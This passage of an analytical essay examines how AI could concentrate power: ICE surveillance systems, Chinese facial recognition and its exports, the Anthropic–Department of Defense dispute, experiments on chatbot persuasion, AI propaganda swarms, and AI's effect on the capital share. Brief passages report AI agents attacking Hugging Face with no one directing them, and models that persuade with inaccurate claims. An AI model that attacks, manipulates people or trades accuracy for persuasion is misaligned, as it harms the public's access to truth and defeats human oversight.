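ICE collects records from state motor vehicle departments, the Social Security Administration, courts and jails, as Jacobs recounts in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration*. It also buys data on utilities, phones and financial activity from companies, and location data from smartphone apps through advertising brokers. Licence-plate readers add a history of where people have driven. Very little of this collection requires advanced AI.

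Linking is harder, because the same person may appear under different spellings, addresses and account names. ICE uses ImmigrationOS, a system built by the software company Palantir, to match identities across incomplete records. Language models can also link people to things they wrote anonymously. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked to their LinkedIn profiles. With the identifying details removed, the agent identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

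These people had made no effort to hide, so they were easier to identify than most anonymous writers. In a more realistic test, the agent worked from partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists and identified nine, though the researchers couldn't confirm every match. Lermen and colleagues think the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, but do so more cheaply. At their cost per person, trying to identify a million people would cost $1 million to $4 million. Until now, most anonymous writers were protected because nobody would spend hours identifying each of them.

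ICE uses AI tools to interpret records, which analysts used to do by hand. One is a language model that summarises tips from the public, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. Another, ELITE, finds addresses in documents that are hard to search, such as warrants and criminal records, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. A third translates social media posts and recognises objects in pictures.

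Some of the same systems flag people or cases. The tip system picks out urgent reports, and ImmigrationOS ranks leads for field officers. The "Hurricane Score", which DHS developed under the Biden administration, estimates how likely a non-citizen under supervision is to miss required check-ins.

Errors matter most at this step, because even a small error rate produces many mistakes in a large population. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are secretly planning a strike. A system that flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else produces a list of 10,089 names, only 90 of them correct. If an officer needs an hour to check each name, checking the list takes more than 1,200 officers a full day. For half the names to be correct, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one uninvolved person in 11,000. A police force that has to justify each arrest in court can do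 little with a list of 10,089 names, but a government that only wants to frighten people could question everyone on it.

In the last step, officers act on the software's output. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that ELITE shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a score for how reliable their address is. Officers can use it to choose neighbourhoods for raids. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* argues that such scores raise questions about warrants and probable cause. If the scores are accurate, officers who visit 50 addresses scored at 80% should expect about ten to be wrong.

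ICE agents on the street use Mobile Fortify, an app that compares a person's face and fingerprints with government records. It misidentified one woman twice during a raid, although ICE has called its results "definitive". People can't refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years even if they match nobody, according to a privacy document quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Agents may use the app on citizens too. MeriTalk reports that ICE was using the app before DHS finished the impact assessment or developed a fail-safe against significant harm.

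ICE says it aims to find particular people, so its surveillance is partly targeted. But the records it searches cover nearly everyone who drives, owns a phone or pays for electricity. If the agency wanted to find people who attended a protest, it could search much of the same data with the same software. Ball describes a hypothetical scenario in which federal agents do this and also use AI personas to get into protesters' private chat groups. Ball says all the technology for it exists.

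The surveillance also affects people officers never visit. Hendrix cites Georgetown University researchers who found that fear of ICE deters people from enrolling in healthcare, reporting crimes and connecting their homes to utilities.

DHS's January 2026 inventory lists 238 AI uses, almost 40% more than six months earlier, but many have little to do with surveillance, such as one that checks whether an uploaded photo is suitable for a work permit. DHS classes 55 of the 238 as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Of these, 35 are in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS decided that ELITE is not high-impact, reasoning that its output is not a principal basis for such decisions. Whether that is true depends on how often officers reject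 the map's suggestions.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Some of the best evidence that surveillance AI can suppress protest comes from China before large language models. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) was one standard deviation higher, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition the next quarter. Purchases increased little beforehand, which suggests that the police were reacting to the unrest.

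It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy more facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. The four economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually brings more unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose stock of police facial recognition was one standard deviation larger. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no reduction to about half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect more modern local government.

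High-resolution cameras alone did not reduce unrest either. When police had both more cameras and more facial recognition, the effect of the weather on unrest fell by about half. This supports Ball's claim that collecting data does little until a person or a machine can examine it.

Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks. This is direct evidence for part of the argument that AI reduces a ruler's need for other people's cooperation. The reduction is limited because people still have to make the arrests. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Protests can fall because people are satisfied, afraid or better at hiding, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

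### The trade in surveillance systems

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) counted 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them (15%) and the United States 215 (13%), with the rest spread across 34 other exporting countries. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of unrest. American exports showed no such pattern.

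Strong democracies made an average of 18.2 purchases of surveillance AI each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Democracies tend to be richer and buy more technology in general, so the economists compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots. They found that autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI than expected from their purchases of those other technologies. The data come largely from announcements and news reports, which may miss sales that companies prefer not to publicise.

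Purchases of Chinese surveillance systems during unrest also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. The systems may not have caused the decline, because a government that wants to stay in power may both buy them and weaken the courts. Some exports serve ordinary policing too. Chinese companies supply African governments with "safe city" systems, paid for with Chinese credit. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* reports that Nigeria is the largest market, and that the systems are used against crime but critics fear governments will use them against the opposition.

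The Chinese company ZTE helped Venezuela's government create a "fatherland card" linked to a database of people's votes, party membership, social media use, finances and medical history. The government appears to use the card to direct state resources to its supporters, according to *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025). The card needed little AI because it gave each person an identity number that linked their records from the start.

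### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 a dispute in the United States tested whether an AI company can forbid its government from using its models for mass surveillance. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

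President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which threatened much more of its business than losing the one contract would have.

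Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August and permanently blocked one of the designations. She found that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also noted a contradiction between Hegseth calling Anthropic a threat and his proposal, days earlier, to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its technology.

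On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in this case covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges cited questions from one agency's researchers that Claude had declined to answer, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The department feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.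 Anthropic had challenged the ruling by 13 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Neither court decided whether the department may use AI for mass surveillance. The California ruling protects a company that criticises the government, but the judge left open whether the company's choices about how customers use its technology are protected speech. The Washington ruling matters more for the period of human-controlled AI, because it lets the department exclude a model partly for the restrictions its developer trained into it. Building models that refuse abusive orders is one of the few safeguards developers can provide themselves, and they can now lose military contracts for doing so.

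The department also has a reasonable case, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and officers can't plan an operation around a tool that may stop working. But a promise to stay within the law protects people only from surveillance that the law forbids. In Guariglia's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blames Congress for leaving Americans' privacy to contract negotiations between officials and companies.

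### Whether competition drives surveillance

Companies seek surveillance work. The 11 firms in the study that Truthout describes received over $310 million from ICE and Customs and Border Protection in 2025, twice as much as the year before. Palantir alone received $81 million from ICE that year and $97 million in 2026. DHS also funds research at companies whose products it may later buy, so some of these products exist because the government asked for them.

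Police surveillance contracts can make a firm more competitive in other markets. In China, facial-recognition firms that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including software for commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. A firm that wants to lead its industry therefore has a reason to bid. However, Beraja and colleagues found no sign that firms without such contracts suffered, which is evidence against the stronger claim that competition forces companies to do surveillance work to survive.

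There is less evidence that companies drop their limits to win contracts. Anthropic loosened some of its terms but risked a large contract, and then much of its other business, to keep the two limits that mattered most to it. Its refusal may not have prevented any surveillance, because the department could turn to other suppliers. If four companies have suitable models and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is only 41%. Their decisions probably aren't independent, since a government that punishes the first company to refuse gives the others a reason to accept its terms. Open-weight models make refusals even less effective, because an agency can run one without its developer's consent.

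Rivalry between states seems to explain less. Chinese police bought facial recognition after protests in their own area, and ICE justifies its systems by the need to enforce immigration law. Neither case depends on a foreign threat. Rivalry has more influence on how much freedom officials get. The Washington court interpreted unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because of national security concerns, and the advocacy groups criticise technology firms in their study for promoting themselves as vital to national security. If relations with China worsen, officials will probably find it easier to defend surveillance on the same grounds. Competition between exporters also makes it hard for one country to keep such systems from a repressive government, which can buy them elsewhere.

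### Domestic politics and law

Mass surveillance may depend more on a country's politics and laws than on AI or competition, since the same technology can have different effects in different countries. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* examines 153 projects that the Chinese company Huawei carried out in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. It estimates what would have happened in each country without the project, using data from countries that received none. In autocracies, Huawei's technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online censorship, and arrests or other punishment for what people wrote online. The study finds none of these effects in democracies, which it attributes to privacy laws, institutions that punish violations, and active civil societies.

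Unlike the research on facial recognition, the study finds that a country's type of government did not determine whether it got Huawei's technology. The two results are compatible, because Huawei mostly sold telecommunications equipment, which every country needs. A democracy and a dictatorship could buy similar networks for similar reasons but use them very differently.

This is strong evidence that institutions matter, but it covers a period when surveillance still needed many people to read what the equipment collected. Cheap AI could put more strain on the same institutions. The finding is also an average, so it doesn't rule out abuse in particular democracies, including those whose courts and press are weakening.

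Some legal limits have held in the United States. In 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar location data from advertising brokers, as ICE does. A law closing that gap would restrict surveillance no matter which company supplied the AI, unlike a contract with a single developer.

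Disclosure rules have worked only in part. The public can examine ELITE and Mobile Fortify because the government requires agencies to list their AI uses. Yet more than 80% of the inventory's risk-management entries appear empty, according to Hendrix, and the department itself decides which systems count as high-impact.

Legal limits also depend on officials obeying them. In January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. The orders concerned people in detention, but ICE also runs surveillance software. An agency that ignores orders to release people may also ignore an order to delete a database, and outsiders would find a deletion much harder to verify than a release.

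## Degraded information environments

Courts, elections and a free press can restrain the people who control AI only if the public can find out what those people are doing. In a degraded information environment, people find it harder to learn what is true, or to know whom to believe. AI could contribute to this in four ways that people often discuss as if they were one:

- A chatbot talks someone into a belief.
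- Propagandists fill websites and social media with cheap content and fake accounts.
- The owners of widely used AI assistants, or governments, influence what the assistants tell everyone.
- People get so used to fakes that they dismiss genuine evidence.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Labels on AI-made videos do not fix a biased AI assistant, and constant warnings about fakes may make people doubt real pictures.

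### Persuasion in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points.

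Tailoring the argument to a participant's views, age, gender or politics added only about 0.4 points, much less than many people had feared. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, but in the British experiment a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

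The number of claims a model made was a much better predictor of how persuasive it was. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. In one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62% when the model was prompted to give facts. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up did no better than one that wasn't. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

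A model's training also mattered more than its size. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o, by choosing the most promising of several candidate replies at each turn. A determined propagandist could therefore still get persuasive AI if the big companies' models refused to help.

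*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The models moved opinion by about 13 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, although they had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a typical 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. A model limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

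The participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their judgments about whether their partner had lied were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People also acted on what they heard. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

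Attitudes to famous politicians are harder to change. Before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (*Chatbots may influence voting intentions*, Nature Asia, 2025).

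According to Scientific American, the largest shift in these experiments came when 500 people discussed a ballot measure that would have legalised psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. People probably have weaker opinions about such a measure than about Trump, so AI persuasion may matter most in contests that get little attention.

Most of the effect fades. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the shift in Lin and colleagues' American experiment remained after a month. In the 2025 British experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations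 was also undetectable after four and a half months.

### From the laboratory to an electorate

Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to find voters who will do it without being paid. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. In their experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign can buy more television time much more easily than it can find more people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot.

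Newer models are better at the second step. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees. A conversation with a model raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. If reaching voters costs the same as before, an improvement of that size would cut the cost per persuaded voter to between $32 and $49, but it would not make voters more willing to start the conversation.

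If a campaign got 2% of voters to have a conversation as effective as those in the 2026 British experiments, average opinion in the electorate would move by 0.26 points, and only 0.04 points would remain at an election ten months later. If the opposing campaign reached 1.5% of voters with an equally persuasive chatbot, the net effect at the election would be about 0.01 points. A campaign would do better by talking to people repeatedly or just before they vote, though the experiments don't show how the effects of many conversations add up.

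The example assumes that both campaigns have equally persuasive AI. If only one side has it, nothing offsets its effect. Even when both sides have it, the companies that supply the models still hold power because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Every model that Chen and colleagues tested argued for the position it was given, so the suppliers were not using that power on those issues.

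### Cheap content and fake accounts

During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 posts, memes and other items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about 2.5 items per employee per week. A language model could write 1,000 posts of 100 words for less than a dollar, even at $5 per million tokens. The Russian material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still disagree about whether it had any effect.

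The best field evidence on AI-written propaganda comes from a website with ties to Russia that started using generative AI. *Generative propaganda* compares the site's articles from before and after the change. AI helped the site publish more disinformation and cover a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones. The study doesn't establish that more people read the site or changed their minds as a result.

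Fake accounts could help such material spread. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of "swarms" of AI agents that imitate how people behave in groups. A hundred such accounts could join a local forum, chat about football for months, and then all object to the same candidate in different words. Other members would think that many of their neighbours had independently reached the same view. People are also more likely to believe a statement they have encountered several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how propagandists have exploited this by posting the same text from many accounts. AI can now reword the text each time, which makes the repetition harder to spot.

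Schroeder and colleagues warn about what AI swarms could do, but they add that the final impact is not predetermined. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July coordinated through a message board without orders from anyone, so coordination is no longer a serious obstacle. Getting a swarm's accounts past identity checks and building an audience for them may be harder.

### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections in November 2026 were the first in which AI-made advertisements appeared regularly. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports that $50,000 was spent on such advertisements in the 2024 election cycle. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates at least $187 million for 2026. More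 than 90% of that money supported Republicans.

Many of the AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm campaigns were too absurd to fool anyone, such as one that showed Democrats in Greek armour hiding inside a Trojan horse. Others were realistic. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video from the Republican Senate campaign committee in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, seems to read out his old social media posts. He wrote the posts but never recorded the video, which was labelled "AI generated" in small type in a corner. In another ad, Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only seen a farm on Instagram.

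Political strategists told KPBS that the ads had made little difference, and many of the candidates they supported lost. This is weak evidence. Democrats already seemed likely to gain seats, so Republicans who used AI might have lost by more without it. Before the vote, other strategists had told The Straits Times that the ads appeared to be effective, but neither group had measured the ads' effect. The midterm ads were also mainly short videos, which resemble the successful laboratory experiments much less than a long conversation would.

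About 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertising, some of which require a label. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Salon, 2026), by researchers from the Wesleyan project, reports that many ads have no label. Viewers can learn from a label that Talarico never made a recording, but a label probably won't make an argument less convincing. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

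### What assistants tell people

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so the owner of a popular assistant doesn't have to persuade anyone to start a conversation. In a survey of American voters that The Standard cites, one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election information in an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

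If 40% of voters use assistants with the same slight slant, and the slant shifts each user's opinion by half a point, average opinion shifts by 0.2 points. That is almost as much as the campaign in the earlier example achieves at first, with far more persuasive conversations. The shift may not fade if people keep asking questions. A small slant in a widely used product could therefore matter more than a highly persuasive campaign chatbot, and it would be harder for users to notice.

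Some owners and governments directly influence the answers AI models give. China requires AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Because the best open-weight models are nearly all Chinese, foreign products built on them may inherit some of these restrictions, though the companies that make those products can retrain the models. In the United States, xAI has acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok steered it towards a particular political topic.

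A slant can also arise without anyone at the company intending it. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found overlapping passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official sources would leave most of them in the collection.

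To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave additional training to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original almost 80% of the time. The original model had answered that China was an autocracy, but the retrained one answered that it was not and cited the "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese news about the same subjects had a weaker effect, so the additional Chinese text alone did not explain the change. However, Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, which probably made it easier to influence than a large commercial model.

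The behaviour of commercial models fits this explanation. When Waight and colleagues asked them the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges who didn't know the study's purpose found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language, answers in that language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This result is only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it is good evidence that state propaganda reaches people through assistants made by foreign companies.

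Small languages are especially vulnerable because they have less independent writing online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. The same pressures also produce broader differences between models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that models from different regions rate political figures differently, and that the divide mostly follows language. The study can't separate the effects of training text, moderation rules and the owners' preferences.

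American campaigns have begun trying to influence what voters learn from language models. The left-wing group Run for Something launched a service that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. On the right, Center for Campaign Innovation director Eric Wilson told *The Atlantic*, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now". His group studies which sources the models cite.

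### Distrust of genuine evidence

If people know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. In 2024, a claim went viral that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were AI fakes. The supposed evidence was that the crowd was not reflected in the side of her plane. The plane was angled away from the crowd, and thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024).

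Fakes can also make real events easier to dismiss. After a Border Patrol agent killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a fake image showed Pretti kneeling with a pistol pointed at his head. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* reports that mainstream news media and at least one member of Congress circulated it. Anyone who wanted to dismiss reports of the real killing could then point to the fake image those outlets had spread.

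Some suspicion is sensible, but it is easy to overdo. If 10 of every 100 videos are fake, someone who believes all of them is wrong 10 times, while someone who believes none is wrong 90 times. So as long as fakes are a minority, people who try to protect themselves by trusting nothing are worse informed than people who are never suspicious. They also become easier to rule badly, because evidence of corruption or violence no longer persuades them.

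There is little evidence on how common this distrust has become. The cases show that people falsely claim real material is fake, but not how many others believe them. The most relevant experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, concerns distrust of AI itself. ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation, after some of them had received a message suggesting that it was politically biased. Those who received the message were less persuaded, even though ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most economists hold. An accusation of bias can therefore protect a false belief from correction, at least in the short run.

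### The sceptical case

Sceptics accept most of the laboratory findings but doubt that they amount to a crisis. They argue that misinformation was easy to produce long before AI and most of it already goes unnoticed, so producing more of it changes little. They also argue that people who want false stories that suit their views can already find plenty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* adds that the hard part of an influence campaign is distribution, which generative AI doesn't make easier.

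Even people who see a false or one-sided message seldom change their behaviour. According to Government Technology's summary of the research, most political persuasion has very small effects at best, and many other things determine how people vote. These include party loyalty, the state of the economy and conversations with friends. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, apply this reasoning to the 2024 elections, in which AI did not have the outsized influence many people had predicted and traditional sources of influence mattered far more.

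*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a review from ten months later, similarly predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, that most people will continue to read little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. The 2026 British experiments support the last point, since only a seventh of a very large effect lasted for most of a year.

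This is a strong case against the idea that deepfakes or chatbots will soon decide national elections, but it is less convincing about assistants. The argument from distribution doesn't apply to a product that people consult every day, and the argument from demand concerns people who look for false stories, while someone who asks an assistant a neutral question wants the truth. Elections are also a poor test of slow changes in what people take for granted. Nobody has yet measured those changes over several years, so the sceptics may be right about them too.

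AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Waldron describes a study in which a chatbot's arguments weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, even when they thought it was a human expert. These people weren't deferring to a machine, so the arguments themselves must have been convincing. Producing many relevant facts quickly is as useful for correcting false beliefs as for creating them.

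Which of these happens more often depends on what AI replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, and that some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. A voter who replaces a partisan website with an accurate assistant is better off. False claims did not make the models in the 2025 experiment more persuasive, so developers could probably make their models more accurate without making them less persuasive. But accurate arguments can still mislead by omitting relevant facts.

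### What competition adds

Rival states have a reason to spread propaganda abroad, and the Russia-linked site shows that propagandists adopt AI when it helps them. However, much of the state influence on AI assistants has a domestic origin, so rivalry didn't create the problem, though it could make it worse. China's scripted news was written mainly for its own citizens and entered foreign models because it was free to copy. Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. They warn that governments now have a reason to produce such text deliberately, especially as good journalism becomes harder for AI companies to obtain.

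Competition between parties explains more of what happened in 2026, though not all of it. AI made attack ads faster and cheaper to produce, and campaigns that wanted an advantage used it. But Republican candidates and groups were behind 80% of the AI ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found by early October. If competition alone had forced campaigns to use AI, Democrats would have had to follow quickly. Their national committees had not done so when The Straits Times reported on the early ads.

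AI companies may sacrifice truth to please users or hold their attention. The closest evidence is OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025, which made the model 3.5 points more persuasive and reduced its share of accurate claims by about 12.5 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see how OpenAI had trained either version, so they can't tell whether a wish to please users caused these changes. Accuracy also varies widely between companies' models, which is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. If users trust a chatbot less once they think it is biased, its maker has a commercial reason to keep it from seeming biased, but could do so by hiding the bias instead of removing it.

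Competing assistants can expose one another's slant when the slant is crude and particular to one company. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. Researchers find subtler differences by putting the same question to several models. Such comparisons are possible only while the public has access to several independent models, and someone who is happy with one assistant's answers has little reason to ask another.

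Competition between AI companies is much less useful against a slant that their models share. Waight and colleagues found the same kind of pro-government slant in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete but train their models on much the same internet text. A Chinese speaker who checks one model against the other may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Asking the same question in English would reveal more of the slant, but only to users who read English.

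Good AI assistants may make other sources worse. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) presents a model in which people choose between AI summaries and content from producers with their own aims. The summaries give people more balanced information, but the producers may respond by making their content more polarised. For example, if readers who want a neutral account get it from an assistant, a newspaper's remaining readers are those who want a partisan one, so it has less reason to be fair. The assistants then have worse material to summarise. This result is theoretical, but the paper notes that by the time researchers can fully observe such polarisation, the new habits may be hard to change.

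## Concentration of wealth

AI could concentrate wealth among people, among firms or among countries, and one of these can happen without the others. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of two private companies that grow 60% to 80% of America's carrots. This adds very little to inequality between Americans because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. A hundred AI companies could compete so hard that none of them had any market power, while their owners still became far richer than the people whose work the AI took over. In a country with no AI companies, people might stay fairly equal among themselves but fall behind other countries, because foreigners would own the AI that did their work.

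### How AI could raise the capital share

Part of a country's income goes to workers as wages, and the rest goes to owners of assets as profits, interest and rent. The owners' part is called the capital share, and it has historically been between 20% and 40% in rich countries, according to Trammell and Patel. A higher capital share usually means more inequality, because people differ much more in what they own than in what they earn. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for American wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

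Suppose the richest tenth of a population receive 70% of capital income and 30% of labour income. If the capital share rises from 40% to 80%, their part of all income goes from 46% to 62%:

0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 30% = 46%

0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 62%

Everyone else's share falls from 54% to 38%, but their total income would stay the same if the economy grew by 42% over the same period.

The example assumes that ownership stays as it was. If the richest tenth's share of capital income fell from 70% to 50%, they would still receive 46% of all income at the higher capital share. If most of the new profits went to companies they own, and their share of capital income rose to 90%, they would receive 78%. AI might also replace well-paid programmers and lawyers first, which would make wages more equal. But with wages only a fifth of income, cutting the richest tenth's share of labour income from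 30% to 20% would reduce their share of all income only from 62% to 60%. The example also leaves out taxes and benefits.

Whether AI raises the capital share depends on how easily firms can use capital in place of workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, there are soon too few workers to use extra capital, just as a carpenter gets little from a third hammer. Capital becomes cheaper and workers more valuable, so the capital share falls. When the elasticity is above 1, extra machines stay useful without extra workers, and the capital share rises.

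In the formula that economists most often use for this,

capital share ÷ labour share = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker, σ is the elasticity and c is a constant. Starting from a capital share of 40%, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity | Capital share if capital per worker doubles | If it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
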